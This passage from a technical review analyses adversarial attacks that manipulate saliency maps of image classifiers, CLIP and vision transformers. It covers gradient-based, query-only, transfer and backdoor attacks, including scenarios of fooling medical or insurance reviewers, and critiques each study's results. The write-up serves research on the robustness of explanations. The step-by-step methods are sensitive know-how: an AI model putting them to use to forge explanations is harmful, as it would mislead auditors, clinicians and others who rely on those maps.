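This breaks the first condition for the attacks in the 2019 experiments, that $g(x_{adv})\approx g(x)$. The first term of the loss is there to change the output, and the attack fails if the output stays the same. In the 2019 attack the label is still right and the explanation misleads, while here the familiar explanation makes a wrong label more credible.

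On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack produced the chosen wrong label in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the network and the attribution method. The average distance between the new maps and the originals was more than 60% lower than after an ordinary attack on the label. The researchers repeated the test on a competition-winning classifier that sorts skin lesions into seven categories. For all four attribution methods, the areas highlighted before and after the attack overlapped by more than 62% of their combined area.

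Completeness might seem to prevent this for integrated gradients. Suppose both maps explain the same output $f$, such as the probability of a disease, and use the same baseline. Their totals then differ by exactly the change in $f$, so

$$\sum_i |h_i(x_{adv})-h_i(x)|\;\ge\;|f(x_{adv})-f(x)|$$

*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* derives a similar inequality by using the original image as a substitute baseline. An attacker who raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.99 must therefore change the map by at least 0.98 in total. According to the paper, viewers may not notice a change of this size, since it can spread over many pixels.

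The limit can also disappear if the system explains whichever class it predicts. Suppose the network gives "healthy" and "disease" a probability of 0.5 each on the baseline. Before the attack, it predicts "healthy" with probability 0.99, so the map's total is 0.49. After the attack, it predicts "disease" with probability 0.99, and the total is again 0.49. Completeness therefore doesn't require the map to change.

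*SingleADV* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of attack from single images to a whole class. It computes one pattern of changes that makes the classifier label photographs of dogs, for example, as "goose" while keeping each photograph's own map. The loss also includes images from other classes, with their correct labels and original maps, so that the pattern affects only the chosen class.

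With pixel changes of at most 7 levels, the attack fooled four convolutional networks on 74% of new images on average. The networks also misclassified 33% of the test images from other classes, though some of these errors may have occurred without the attack. An error rate that high would probably attract attention even if every map looked normal, although Abdukhamidov and colleagues describe this side effect as limited.

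## How much access to the model does the attacker need?

The 2019 attack needs the network's weights because it computes gradients through the network. An attacker who sees only the system's outputs can search for a manipulated image by trial and error, but this takes tens of thousands of queries per image and probably alters the image more. An attacker who can't query the system has to compute the image on a different network and hope that the effect carries over.

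Each level of access suits different people. These examples are scenarios, not reported cases:

| Access | Who might have it | What they might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | The owner of a classifier, facing an auditor | Maps that hide what the classifier relies on |
| Outputs and maps | A supplier of annotated scans, whose customer checks them with an online classifier | Acceptance of badly annotated scans, because the map agrees with the annotation |
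| No queries | A claimant who submits one scan to an insurer | A map that seems to support the claimed injury |

### With the weights and gradients

People other than a model's owner can also have full access to it. Anyone can download a pretrained version of VGG-16, the network used in most of these experiments. A supplier whose customer uses that version unchanged could run the whole attack on their own copy.

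A model's owner has a reason to manipulate its explanations, because they affect how much people trust the model. Baniecki and Biecek describe a user study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which the explanations were sets of rules about bail decisions. People trusted the model less when the rules mentioned race or gender, and more when they mentioned features relevant to the task. The owner of an image classifier could have a similar motive. For example, if a chest X-ray classifier relied on a hospital's marker in the corner of the scan, its owner would want saliency maps that highlight the lungs instead.

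However, manipulated images help the owner only if the owner supplies them. If the auditor brings their own scans, the owner has to tamper with the model or falsify the maps. Baniecki and Biecek cite work by Merrer and Trédan on a remote service that hides a biased model by returning explanations of a different, fair-looking one. Users needed an impractically large number of queries to detect this. An owner who runs the explanation software can often cheat more easily without changing the images.

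The attacker's chances also depend on who reads the map. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) sorts attacks by the user's expertise and assumes that an expert will notice a wrong output or a wrong explanation. That is not always true for saliency maps. A radiologist can see that a map misses a tumour, but cannot tell from the scan which pixels the network used. If the network relied on a marker in the corner of the scan and the manipulated map highlighted the tumour, the radiologist would have no reason to doubt the map.

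Non-experts may be easier to mislead. Baniecki and Biecek report a study by Schneider and colleagues in which 140 online workers judged whether a classifier had labelled film reviews correctly. Manipulated explanations deceived many of them, though the study used text rather than images.

### With outputs and maps only

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues call their attack AttaXAI. It never differentiates the network, but it assumes that every query returns both the class probabilities and the attribution map. The attacker gets the target map by submitting the target image, and then improves the other image in rounds:

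1. The attacker draws $n$ random perturbations $z_1,\dots,z_n$ from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. The attacker adds each perturbation to the current image and submits the $n$ results.
3. The attacker scores each result with the same kind of loss as in the 2019 attack, a weighted sum of the map error and the output error. The score of perturbation $z_k$ is $\mathcal{L}_k$.
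4. The attacker estimates the direction in which the loss rises:

$$\widehat{\nabla\mathcal{L}}=\frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_k\,z_k$$

5. The attacker moves the image a little in the opposite direction, adjusts $\sigma$ in a similar way, and starts the next round.

The estimate points toward perturbations with a high loss, so the opposite direction leads toward perturbations with a lower loss. Researchers call such methods evolution strategies. The published pseudocode adds the estimate to the image instead of subtracting it, which is presumably a mistake because it would make the match worse. The search stops after 50,000 queries.

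This attack needs no softplus copy, because some of the random perturbations carry the image across a kink in the ReLU network. In the two-pixel network, gradient descent stalls at the image $(1.01,1.00)$, where the map is $(1,0)$ and the target is $(0,1)$. With $\sigma=0.01$, pixel 2 is brighter than pixel 1 in about 24% of the perturbed images, and these images return exactly the target map. The noise in them has mostly darkened pixel 1 and brightened pixel 2, so a step based on the estimate goes in the right direction.

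The disadvantage is that each query yields only one number, the score, while an image for VGG-16 has 150,528 values to adjust. Suppose the loss had the same slope throughout the search. After $N$ queries on an image with $d$ values, the cosine of the angle between the total change and the ideal direction would be about

$$\cos\theta\approx\sqrt{\frac{N}{N+d}}$$

For 50,000 queries the cosine is 0.50, so only a quarter of the squared change to the image would help and the rest would be random noise. For a CIFAR-100 image, which has 3,072 values, the cosine would be 0.97. The real loss is curved, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a black-box attack on a large image has to add a lot of noise.

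#### What a returned map gives away

An attacker could learn more from each query if the service returned gradient maps. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, notes that a service can hide a model's parameters and still return its gradients, which can be almost as informative as white-box access.

The same applies to targeted manipulation. The gradient of the map term is $2Hv$, where $v=h(x_{adv})-h^t$ is the current mismatch and $H$ holds the second derivatives. The attacker can approximate the product from two maps:

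$$Hv\approx\frac{h(x_{adv}+\epsilon v)-h(x_{adv})}{\epsilon}$$

Each step would then need only one extra query instead of a round of random ones. On a ReLU network, $\epsilon$ has to be large enough to cross some kinks. The service would also have to return signed scores for all three colour channels, because merging them into absolute values removes information the formula requires. AttaXAI does not use this shortcut, so its query count may overstate how many queries an attacker needs when a service returns full gradient maps.

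A service that returns probabilities but no maps is much harder to attack in this way. The attacker could work out a gradient map by changing one input value at a time and watching the output, but a single map for VGG-16 would take about 150,000 queries. However, *SoK* warns that privacy attacks can continue after a service stops providing explanations, because attackers can derive their own.

### What AttaXAI achieved

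Vitrack Tamam and colleagues tested AttaXAI on VGG-16 and Inception-v3 with ImageNet photographs, and on VGG-16 and MobileNet with CIFAR-100. They attacked five explanation methods: the gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT. For each combination of network, dataset and method, they took 100 random pairs of images, used the map of one as the target, and altered the other without ever changing its predicted class.

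They rank the methods by the median squared error between the final map and its target:

| Network and images | Smallest error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Gradient, guided backpropagation | LRP, gradient × input, DeepLIFT |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Gradient | Guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |

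From the VGG-16 results, they conclude that the gradient is the riskiest method to rely on and guided backpropagation the safest. This conclusion is weak, partly because guided backpropagation ranks as the riskiest on Inception-v3. MSE is also not a valid way to rank methods that spread their scores differently. In Rieger and Hansen's white-box test, guided backpropagation maps correlated slightly more strongly with their targets than gradient maps did.

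They call MobileNet more robust than VGG-16 because its errors are lower, but elsewhere they treat a lower error as a sign of a more successful attack.

#### How close are the maps?

For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the reported map error fell by about a third, from $1.2\times10^{-9}$ after 10,000 queries to $7.9\times10^{-10}$ after 50,000. The table does not include the error at the start of the search, so it does not show how much the attack reduced the error overall.

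The final error is hard to interpret even on its own. The size of these errors suggests that the scores in each map add up to one. If so, the same error could mean no match at all for a method with fairly even maps, or a correlation of 0.89 for a method whose scores have a standard deviation of three times the mean. The example pictures show a resemblance, but the errors in the table aren't enough to distinguish a good match from no match.

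The figure for Inception-v3 after 50,000 queries is $3.3\times10^{-7}$, more than 400 times as large as the one for VGG-16. This is probably a misprint, since both networks classify ImageNet photographs and the example maps look similarly successful.

More queries would not necessarily help, because in many runs the map error stopped falling after about 25,000 queries. However, Vitrack Tamam and colleagues expect more queries to improve the results for guided backpropagation, the one method for which the search on VGG-16 and ImageNet usually failed to converge.

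#### How visible is the change?

While the map error for VGG-16 fell, the squared error between the original and manipulated images rose to 0.033. The square root of this is 0.18. What that looks like depends on the unstated pixel scale:

| If the pixel values | Typical change, in brightness levels out of 255 |
|---|---|
| Run from 0 to 1 | 46 |
| Run from −1 to 1 | 23 |
| Have the usual ImageNet normalisation | About 10 |
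| Run from 0 to 255 | 0.2 |

On the first scale, the change would be plainly visible as grain. Most viewers in Redgrave and Czajka's study noticed altered photographs when the limit on the change was 8 levels, and even a typical change here would be 10. The change would be invisible only on the last scale, which pretrained networks seldom use for input.

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues tried to limit the change to the image by adding the image error to the loss, but this did not improve the results. Instead, they kept the random noise small and reduced it after each round. They found that larger steps and fewer perturbations per round altered the image more. This fits the estimate above, because a direction based on fewer perturbations is noisier.

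#### Would a service allow it?

At one query per second, a service would take almost 14 hours to answer 50,000 queries, all for nearly identical versions of one picture. An operator who limits queries per customer or checks for near-duplicates could stop the attack long before it finished. The supplier of annotated scans would have to repeat the attack for each scan. AttaXAI is therefore more practical against software that the attacker can run privately but can't see inside, such as a diagnostic program with encrypted weights.

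### A one-step attack without a target map

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, avoid the long search by copying pixels from another photograph. They need only the network's predictions and explanations:

1. The attacker submits the original image, such as a dog, and notes the class with the second-highest probability, such as "cat".
2. From a collection of photographs, the attacker picks one that the network classifies as a cat with very high confidence.
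3. The attacker computes the cat photograph's attribution map and selects a share $k$ of its input values, those with the highest positive scores.
4. At these positions only, the attacker blends a little of the cat into the dog:

$$x_{adv}=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,x_{cat}$$

Pesce and colleagues tried blending strengths $\alpha$ from 0.03 to 0.15 and shares $k$ from 1% to 80%. They used ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches.

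By the definition used here, the attack by Pesce and colleagues is untargeted. It inserts the pixels that mattered most in the cat photograph, so it might seem likely to produce the cat's map, but they neither aim for this nor measure it. Their stated goal is to maximise the difference from the original map, and they report the sum of the absolute changes in the scores as a percentage of the original map's total. A result of 100% means that the map has changed a great deal, but it does not indicate what the new map looks like.

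They also compare it with adding Gaussian noise to the image. The table gives their results for a blending strength of 0.06 and a share of 5%. DeepLIFT SHAP, the second method, averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference inputs.

| Method and network | Map change, attack | Map change, noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, ResNet-18 | 52.9% | 45.7% | 1.84 | 0.65 |
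| Gradient, ViT-B/16 | 64.1% | 31.5% | 1.42 | 0.32 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP, ResNet-18 | 39.8% | 41.2% | 1.72 | 0.65 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP, ViT-B/16 | 87.1% | 43.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

Pesce and colleagues write that the attack significantly outperforms noise at equal strength. This holds for ViT-B/16, where the attack changed the maps about twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, the attack's advantage is small for the gradient. For DeepLIFT SHAP, noise changed the maps slightly more at every strength when the attack used 1% or 5% of the values.

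The attack also changes the network's confidence in the predicted class by several times as much as the noise does, so a fairer comparison would hold the change in confidence constant. For gradient maps on ViT-B/16, the attack in the table changed the map by 64.1% and the confidence by 1.42 points. Stronger noise, at a setting of 0.12 and 20%, changed the confidence by the same amount and the map by 70.5%. The stronger noise may be easier to see, so it isn't necessarily the better attack, but the result suggests that much of the attack's effect comes simply from disturbing the image. The method is of little use to an attacker who wants a particular map.

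### With no queries at all

An attacker who cannot query the system can compute the image on a substitute, or surrogate, network. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines this case strictly for attacks on the label, allowing the attacker full access to the surrogate but no queries to the real target while making the image. The claimant who submits one scan to an insurer would be in this position and would never find out whether the attack had worked.

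An image changed to get a wrong label from one network often gets a wrong label from others too, but a chosen saliency map probably transfers less well. To change a label, the attacker only has to raise one class score above the others, and many different changes to the image will do that. Matching a gradient map requires switching a particular combination of ReLUs, and in a network with different weights, the ReLUs switch at different inputs. Even on a single network, images that Rieger and Hansen manipulated for one attribution method worked much less well on another method.

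Vitrack Tamam and colleagues suggest that transfer between networks could remove the need for feedback from the model, but leave this to future work. The most direct evidence since then concerns time series rather than images. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) computes inputs designed to produce both a chosen label and a chosen explanation, then tests them on an independently trained second classifier and explainer. The attack transferred better than two earlier ones in both directions between the two systems, for both the label and the explanation.

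Both systems used transformer classifiers, with two closely related explanation methods, TimeX and TimeX++. These similarities favour transfer, and the paper leaves fully black-box attacks of this kind to future work. For images, researchers have tested transfer between CLIP models, which link pictures with text.

### A trigger built into the network

An attacker who trained the network doesn't need to query it later. Fang and Choromanska (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, train classifiers that produce a wrong saliency map whenever an image contains a certain pattern. For chest X-rays, the pattern is a Moiré effect, the wavy lines that often appear in a photograph of a screen. The label stays the same, but the map highlights a place that the attacker chose during training.

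This looks like an attack through the image alone, but it depends on model tampering. The attacker starts with an ordinary trained network and adjusts its weights with two losses, one for clean images $x$ and one for images $x_{trig}$ that contain the pattern:

$$\mathcal{L}_{clean}=b\,\mathcal{L}_{class}+a\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(h(x),h_{ref}(x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{trig}=b\,\mathcal{L}_{class}+\mathrm{MSE}\big(h(x_{trig}),h^t\big)$$

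Here $\mathcal{L}_{class}$ penalises wrong labels, $h_{ref}$ is the map the network gave before tampering, and $a$ and $b$ are weights (a common scaling factor is left out). The first loss keeps the maps of clean images as they were, so a customer who tests the network on ordinary scans finds nothing wrong. The second pulls the maps of images with the pattern toward $h^t$. On an untampered network, the same Moiré lines would not produce the attacker's map.

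Fang and Choromanska use the same target map for all images, with high scores along the border, where the object is unlikely to be. They tested the attack on X-rays with DenseNet-121. On images with the trigger pattern, it succeeded by their criterion 84% of the time for Grad-CAM, 75% for gradient maps and 94% for VisualBackProp, a method that combines feature maps without using gradients. They set a different threshold for each method, so the three rates are not comparable. When the trigger was a photo filter and the network was a ResNet-50 trained on bird photographs, the attack on gradient maps succeeded only 44% of the time.

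The tampering hardly affected the diagnoses. On clean X-rays, the Grad-CAM version and the original network both had an AUROC of 0.837. AUROC is a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

This attack differs from the 2019 attack in three ways. The pattern is visible, but it does not need to be hidden because it looks like a common fault in a photo. The attacker has to fix the target map in advance, while someone who computes a manipulated image can choose a new target for each picture. Someone other than the attacker might also set off the trigger, such as a doctor who innocently photographs a scan on a monitor.

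The realistic attacker here is an untrusted supplier of models. Fang and Choromanska note that many users download networks or pay others to train them. Such a supplier might want to cause harm or discredit a customer, though changing the diagnoses themselves would usually be easier. Fang and Choromanska also reverse the scheme, so that the map is correct only when the pattern is present. An owner could then limit correct explanations to selected users by giving only them the pattern.

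### Has anyone done this outside research?

None of the attacks described here comes from a real audit, clinic or court case. The survey by Baniecki and Biecek lists 25 works on attacking explanations or exploiting them to reveal private data. The experiments in these works use datasets such as ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and records of bail decisions.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A successful attack leaves a correct label and a plausible map, so a victim would have little reason to investigate. Still, most people in these scenarios have simpler options. An owner can falsify the maps, and a model supplier can tamper with the weights. Manipulated images are most useful to someone who controls the image but neither the network nor the explanation software, and that person usually has the least access to the model.

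## Does it work on vision transformers and vision–language models?

The 2019 experiment and the studies that built on it most closely used convolutional networks. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches, and vision–language models such as CLIP compare images with text. Researchers have changed the saliency maps of both kinds of model while keeping the predicted class. But no published work appears to have repeated the 2019 test on a transformer, making the whole map match a target while keeping the output nearly constant.

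### What serves as the map

A vision transformer splits an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and adds an extra token called the class token. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. Many vision transformers then compute their prediction from the class token's final value.

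The attention weights of layer $l$ form a matrix $A^{(l)}$, in which entry $A^{(l)}_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ in the update of token $i$. The simplest map consists of the class token's weights in the last layer, which *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025) calls raw attention. Attention rollout traces the weights back through all $L$ layers by multiplying the matrices:

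$$\text{rollout}=A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

The class token's row of the product gives one score per patch. For example, the class token might get 70% of its information from token 3 in the last layer, and token 3 might have got 50% of its information from token 8 in the layer before. This route adds 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to the score of patch 8.

Rollout needs only the forward pass, but it ignores which class the network predicts, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. A photograph of a dog and a cat therefore has the same rollout map for both classes. A method by Chefer and colleagues makes the map class-specific by replacing each matrix with

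$$\bar{A}^{(l)}=I+\mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(l)}\odot Q^{(l)}\big)^{+}$$

Here $\nabla A^{(l)}$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, and $Q^{(l)}$ is a relevance score from LRP. $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the parallel copies of the attention operation, and the plus sign removes negative values. The identity matrix $I$ stands for connections that skip the operation.

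*HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 saliency methods on ten architectures and found that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformer. A successful attack on one kind of saliency map is therefore weak evidence that the others are vulnerable.

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its embedding with those of several texts, such as "bench" and "cat", and picks the closest. The same comparison for each patch gives a map:

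$$h_p(x)=z_p(x)^{\top}t$$

where $z_p$ is the embedding of patch $p$ and $t$ that of the text, both scaled to length 1. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, call this similarity map the most direct explanation of CLIP. They draw it by enlarging it to the size of the image and rescaling it so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest 1.

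The rescaling can make a small change look large. Suppose four patches have similarities of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23, so the first is the darkest in the picture and the last is the brightest. An attacker who raises the first patch's similarity by only 0.04, to 0.24, makes it the brightest.

### Why first derivatives are enough

Steering a gradient map takes second derivatives, but a similarity map consists of ordinary outputs of the image encoder. The gradient of the map term is then

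$$\nabla\sum_p (h_p-h^t_p)^2 = 2\sum_p (h_p-h^t_p)\,\nabla h_p$$

It contains only first derivatives, and one backward pass computes the whole sum. The same is true of raw attention and rollout. The method by Chefer and colleagues uses $\nabla A^{(l)}$, so attacking it still requires second derivatives. However, vision transformers usually have smooth activation functions such as GELU instead of ReLUs, so the attacker doesn't need a copy of the network with softplus activations.

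In CLIP's transformer encoders, the prediction comes from the class token, while the similarity map comes from the patch tokens, whose final embeddings do not enter the prediction. This also helps the attacker, because no property like completeness ties the map to the output. The attacker still can't set the map and the prediction independently, because both depend on the same pixels and earlier layers.

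### X-Shift

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, a paper by Babadi and Karimipour for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, describes X-Shift, an attack on CLIP's similarity maps. The attacker chooses a word, such as "ground" for a photograph of a bench, and tries to move the heatmap to the part of the image that word describes while CLIP still predicts "bench". X-Shift's loss has four weighted terms.

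The explanation term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{xai}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\in \mathrm{Top}K}s_{i,t}+\frac{\alpha}{P-K}\sum_{i\notin \mathrm{Top}K}s_{i,t}$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the similarity between patch $i$ and the chosen word, and $P$ is the number of patches. It makes the $K$ patches that best match the word match it even better, and the others less well. The prediction term penalises a fall in the probability of the original class. The margin term penalises each patch that is not closer to the chosen word than to every other class, by a fixed margin.

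The fourth term, $\sum_p m_p\log m_p$, where $m_p$ is each patch's share of the map after a softmax, is meant to concentrate the map on a few patches, but lowering it spreads the map out. The published algorithm also updates the image in the direction that raises the total loss. Reversing the update would correct the other three terms but not this one, so anyone who reimplements the attack has to reverse the update and also flip the sign of the fourth term.

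After each step, the attacker keeps only the $k$ largest changes to the image and undoes the rest. In a comparison with ordinary attacks on the label, X-Shift ran for 400 steps and changed no pixel value by more than 4 of 255 brightness levels ($\varepsilon=4/255$).

Babadi and Karimipour tested three CLIP models, ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, on photographs from ImageNet, Flickr30k and MS-COCO. They report the overlap between the top patches of the clean and manipulated maps, which is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one. An overlap of $u$ means that the maps share $2u/(1+u)$ of their top patches. The table gives this share in brackets.

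| Images | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.49 (66%) | 0.45 (62%) | 0.55 (71%) |
| MS-COCO | 0.61 (76%) | 0.56 (71%) | 0.58 (74%) |
| Flickr30k | 0.84 (91%) | 0.87 (93%) | 0.73 (84%) |

Even on ImageNet, where the attack worked best, more than 60% of the top patches stayed the same. On Flickr30k, most maps hardly changed. This is much less control than the paper claims when it concludes that an attacker can manipulate explanations "arbitrarily".

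#### Did the maps reach the target?

The overlap measures how much the new map differs from the clean map. It doesn't measure closeness to a target map, because X-Shift has none. The attacker chooses a word, and the network determines which patches match it best, so the attacker controls the highlighted location only indirectly.

The text used to produce the map also matters. A reviewer who wants to know why CLIP predicted "bench" would look at the map for "bench". The explanation term acts on the similarities to "ground", and only the margin term involves the patches' similarities to "bench". Babadi and Karimipour measure the overlap on the map for "a target concept". If that concept is the attacker's word, the table shows changes in a map that the reviewer may never see.

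In the example pictures, heatmaps move from objects to the background, for instance from a bench to a wall. But a heatmap that highlights the background is not a reliable sign of an attack. Li and colleagues found that CLIP's similarity maps tend to favour the background over the object even on unaltered photographs, with both convolutional and transformer encoders. They also found that the map for an empty text resembles the noise in maps for real labels.

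Babadi and Karimipour also tested which terms of the loss are necessary:

| Terms in the loss | Overlap with the clean map | Similarity to the chosen word | Largest change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.786 | 0.2406 | 0.000066 |
| Explanation term only | 0.818 | 0.2405 | 0.000060 |
| Prediction and margin terms only | 0.724 | 0.2364 | 0.000540 |

The variant without the explanation term has the lowest overlap. This is the strongest shift by the paper's definition, but the paper describes it as minimal when discussing the table. It also attributes the ninefold rise in the probability change to removing the prediction term, but in the table the rise occurs when the explanation term is removed.

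Swapping the last two row labels would resolve both conflicts. But the explanation term alone would then give the lowest similarity to the chosen word, even though it is supposed to raise that similarity. The similarity hardly differs between the variants anyway, and without its value for the clean image, it is unclear whether the attack raised it.

#### Did the output stay constant?

In the main experiment, no class probability changed by more than 0.004. However, the same paper's ordinary attacks changed CLIP's predicted class with probability changes of only 0.0014 to 0.0061, so the class probabilities were probably almost equal to begin with.

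A likely reason is that the prediction term applies softmax directly to the similarities, whereas CLIP normally divides them by about 0.01 first. Without this division, each of the 80 classes has a probability close to 0.0125, and raising one similarity by 0.1 adds only about 0.0013 to that class's probability. With it, the same rise would multiply the class's odds by about 22,000.

The cosine similarity between the clean and manipulated class-token embeddings is more informative. It was between 0.93 and 0.98 in seven of the nine combinations, but only about 0.81 (an angle of about 36 degrees) for ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 on ImageNet. Two of the three largest map changes in the main experiment therefore came with a considerable change in the embedding that CLIP uses for its prediction.

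The abstract also states that ordinary attacks fail to shift explanations in the same way, even with much larger changes to the image. In the comparison, however, the ordinary attacks moved the maps further than X-Shift did, with overlaps of 0.15 to 0.20 on ViT-L/14, against 0.23 for X-Shift. They also changed the label, and they were allowed to alter pixels by 32 times as much. Testing every attack with the same limit would show how much of the effect is specific to X-Shift.

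#### Access and transfer between CLIP models

Every step of X-Shift uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Babadi and Karimipour's threat model assumes the attacker has gradients, although they write that the method needs no access to the model's parameters or architecture. In practice, the attacker needs either the weights, which are public for CLIP, or a service that returns gradients.

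An attacker without either would have to compute the image on one CLIP model and use it against another. The table gives the overlap with the clean map in that case:

| Computed on | Tested on ViT-B/16 | Tested on ViT-B/32 | Tested on ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.47 |

Images computed on ViT-B/32 worked almost as well on the other two models, while those computed on ViT-L/14 had little effect on the others. The rank correlation between the clean and manipulated maps was between 0.87 and 0.99 across models, so most patches kept roughly the same rank. Random noise also changes maps, and Babadi and Karimipour did not test noise of the same size, so part of the apparent transfer may not be due to the attack.

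They also show that the images alter the maps of three other explanation methods, ScoreCAM, RISE and a gradient-based one. Their evidence is pictures, and they concede that these methods give diffuse maps for CLIP even on clean images.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) gives more examples of transfer, in which images computed on ViT-L/14 also moved the explanation maps of ViT-B/16 away from the object, such as a dog. But the attack aims to change the output of vision–language models, so the maps would be expected to change too.

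### A-SAGE

A-SAGE, an attack that Zheng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, presented at the AAAI conference, makes a vision transformer predict a wrong class and tries to supply a plausible map for the mistake. It works on AttnLRP, a version of LRP with special rules for attention layers. The attacker first computes the map of the clean image and marks the patches with the highest scores. The loss then has three parts:

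- The classification term lowers the score and probability of the true class.
- The attention term spreads out the attention weights in every layer.
- The map term lowers the relevance of the marked patches and raises that of all the others.

The attention term has the same form as X-Shift's fourth term, but here spreading is the intention.

Zheng and colleagues computed manipulated images from 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using one transformer for each image, and tested them on other networks. The table gives the percentage of images that each of those other networks misclassified.

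| Computed on | ViT-B | DeiT-B | TNT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-S | 79.4 | 91.2 | 81.5 | 49.7 |
| DeiT-Dis | 67.1 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 43.8 |
| ConViT-B | 54.9 | 80.1 | 64.2 | 27.3 |
| ViT-B | 99.8 (same network) | 46.0 | 40.6 | 21.6 |

The first three columns show results for transformers, and ResNet-50 is convolutional. The rates count only wrong labels, so an image counts as a success regardless of its map. With DeiT-Dis as the source, the classification term alone fooled other transformers 76% of the time on average, and adding the attention and map terms raised this to 83%. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, twice the largest limit in Redgrave and Czajka's study of visibility.

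Zheng and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the AttnLRP maps before and after the attack. On the networks used to compute the attacked images, the values were concentrated around zero, which means that the maps changed greatly, but not that they came to match a chosen map. The abstract describes steering toward "a desired target", whereas the loss only reverses the importance of patches. The evidence that a false explanation transfers to other networks comes from pictures.

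In one example, ViT-B's prediction for an image of an espresso changes to "eggnog", and its saliency map moves to the white froth. ConViT-B classifies the same image as "face powder" and highlights the smooth, round surface of the coffee. Zheng and colleagues regard such maps as forged justifications, but the maps may equally be correct explanations of wrong predictions, since it makes sense to highlight froth if the network now detects eggnog.

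The published algorithm makes the second reading more likely, because during the attack it always computes the map for the true class, espresso. A reviewer would probably see the map for the predicted class, eggnog, and the loss has no term that would make that map convincing.

A-SAGE therefore doesn't show whether an attacker can change the map while keeping the output constant. An attacker could combine its map term with a term that holds the class scores constant, and differentiate the combined loss in the same way. But Zheng and colleagues don't test this, and in their experiments the change in the prediction may account for much of the change in the map.

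### Other attacks on transformer explanations

Several other experiments meet some of the 2019 attack's requirements. *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2025) describes AdViT, an attack that uses the clean image's own map as its target. It makes the classifier give a wrong label while the map stays close to the original. Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested it on four families of transformer (ViT, DeiT, Swin and T2T-ViT) with two kinds of map. One comes from the method by Chefer and colleagues, and the other comes from small added modules that score each patch and drop the unimportant ones.

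The attack reportedly produced a wrong label on every image, both with full access to the network and in a black-box version that uses a genetic algorithm. The network's confidence in the wrong label reached 98% with full access and 76% without. Keeping the image's original saliency map is easier than reproducing one from another photograph, as was true of earlier attacks of this kind on convolutional networks.

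Changing the label while preserving the map may be even easier with rollout. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) ran three ordinary attacks on DeiT-S's label and compared the rollout maps before and after. The average correlations were between 0.87 and 0.92, although the attacks were not designed to preserve the maps.

An attacker who accepts a visible change can choose where some of the attention goes. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), an adversarial patch drew part of DeiT's attention to the patch's location, while similar patches hardly affected a ResNet's saliency maps. These patches were designed to change the label, so they also fail the condition that the output stay the same.

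*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, tests an untargeted attack on four transformers and three sets of medical images. The attack lowers the scores of the most important pixels in the original map while keeping the predicted class fixed, with changes of at most 2 brightness levels and 100 steps per image. Pesce and colleagues also aim to keep the class fixed with their one-step attack, which changed maps more on a transformer than on a ResNet.

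The results depended heavily on the attribution method. The SSIM between the original and manipulated maps, where a lower value means a larger change, was 0.53 to 1.00 for AttnLRP and 0.27 to 0.59 for LibraGrad, another method for transformers. The table compares the attack with ordinary JPEG compression on photographs of skin lesions.

| Network | AttnLRP, attack | AttnLRP, JPEG | LibraGrad, attack | LibraGrad, JPEG |
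|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| DeiT | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| PiT | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| MedViT | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, compression changed the maps more than the attack did. The compression was severe enough to lower the networks' accuracy from about 93% to between 72% and 80%. Still, an attack that changes a map less than compression does is a weak test of whether the map resists manipulation.

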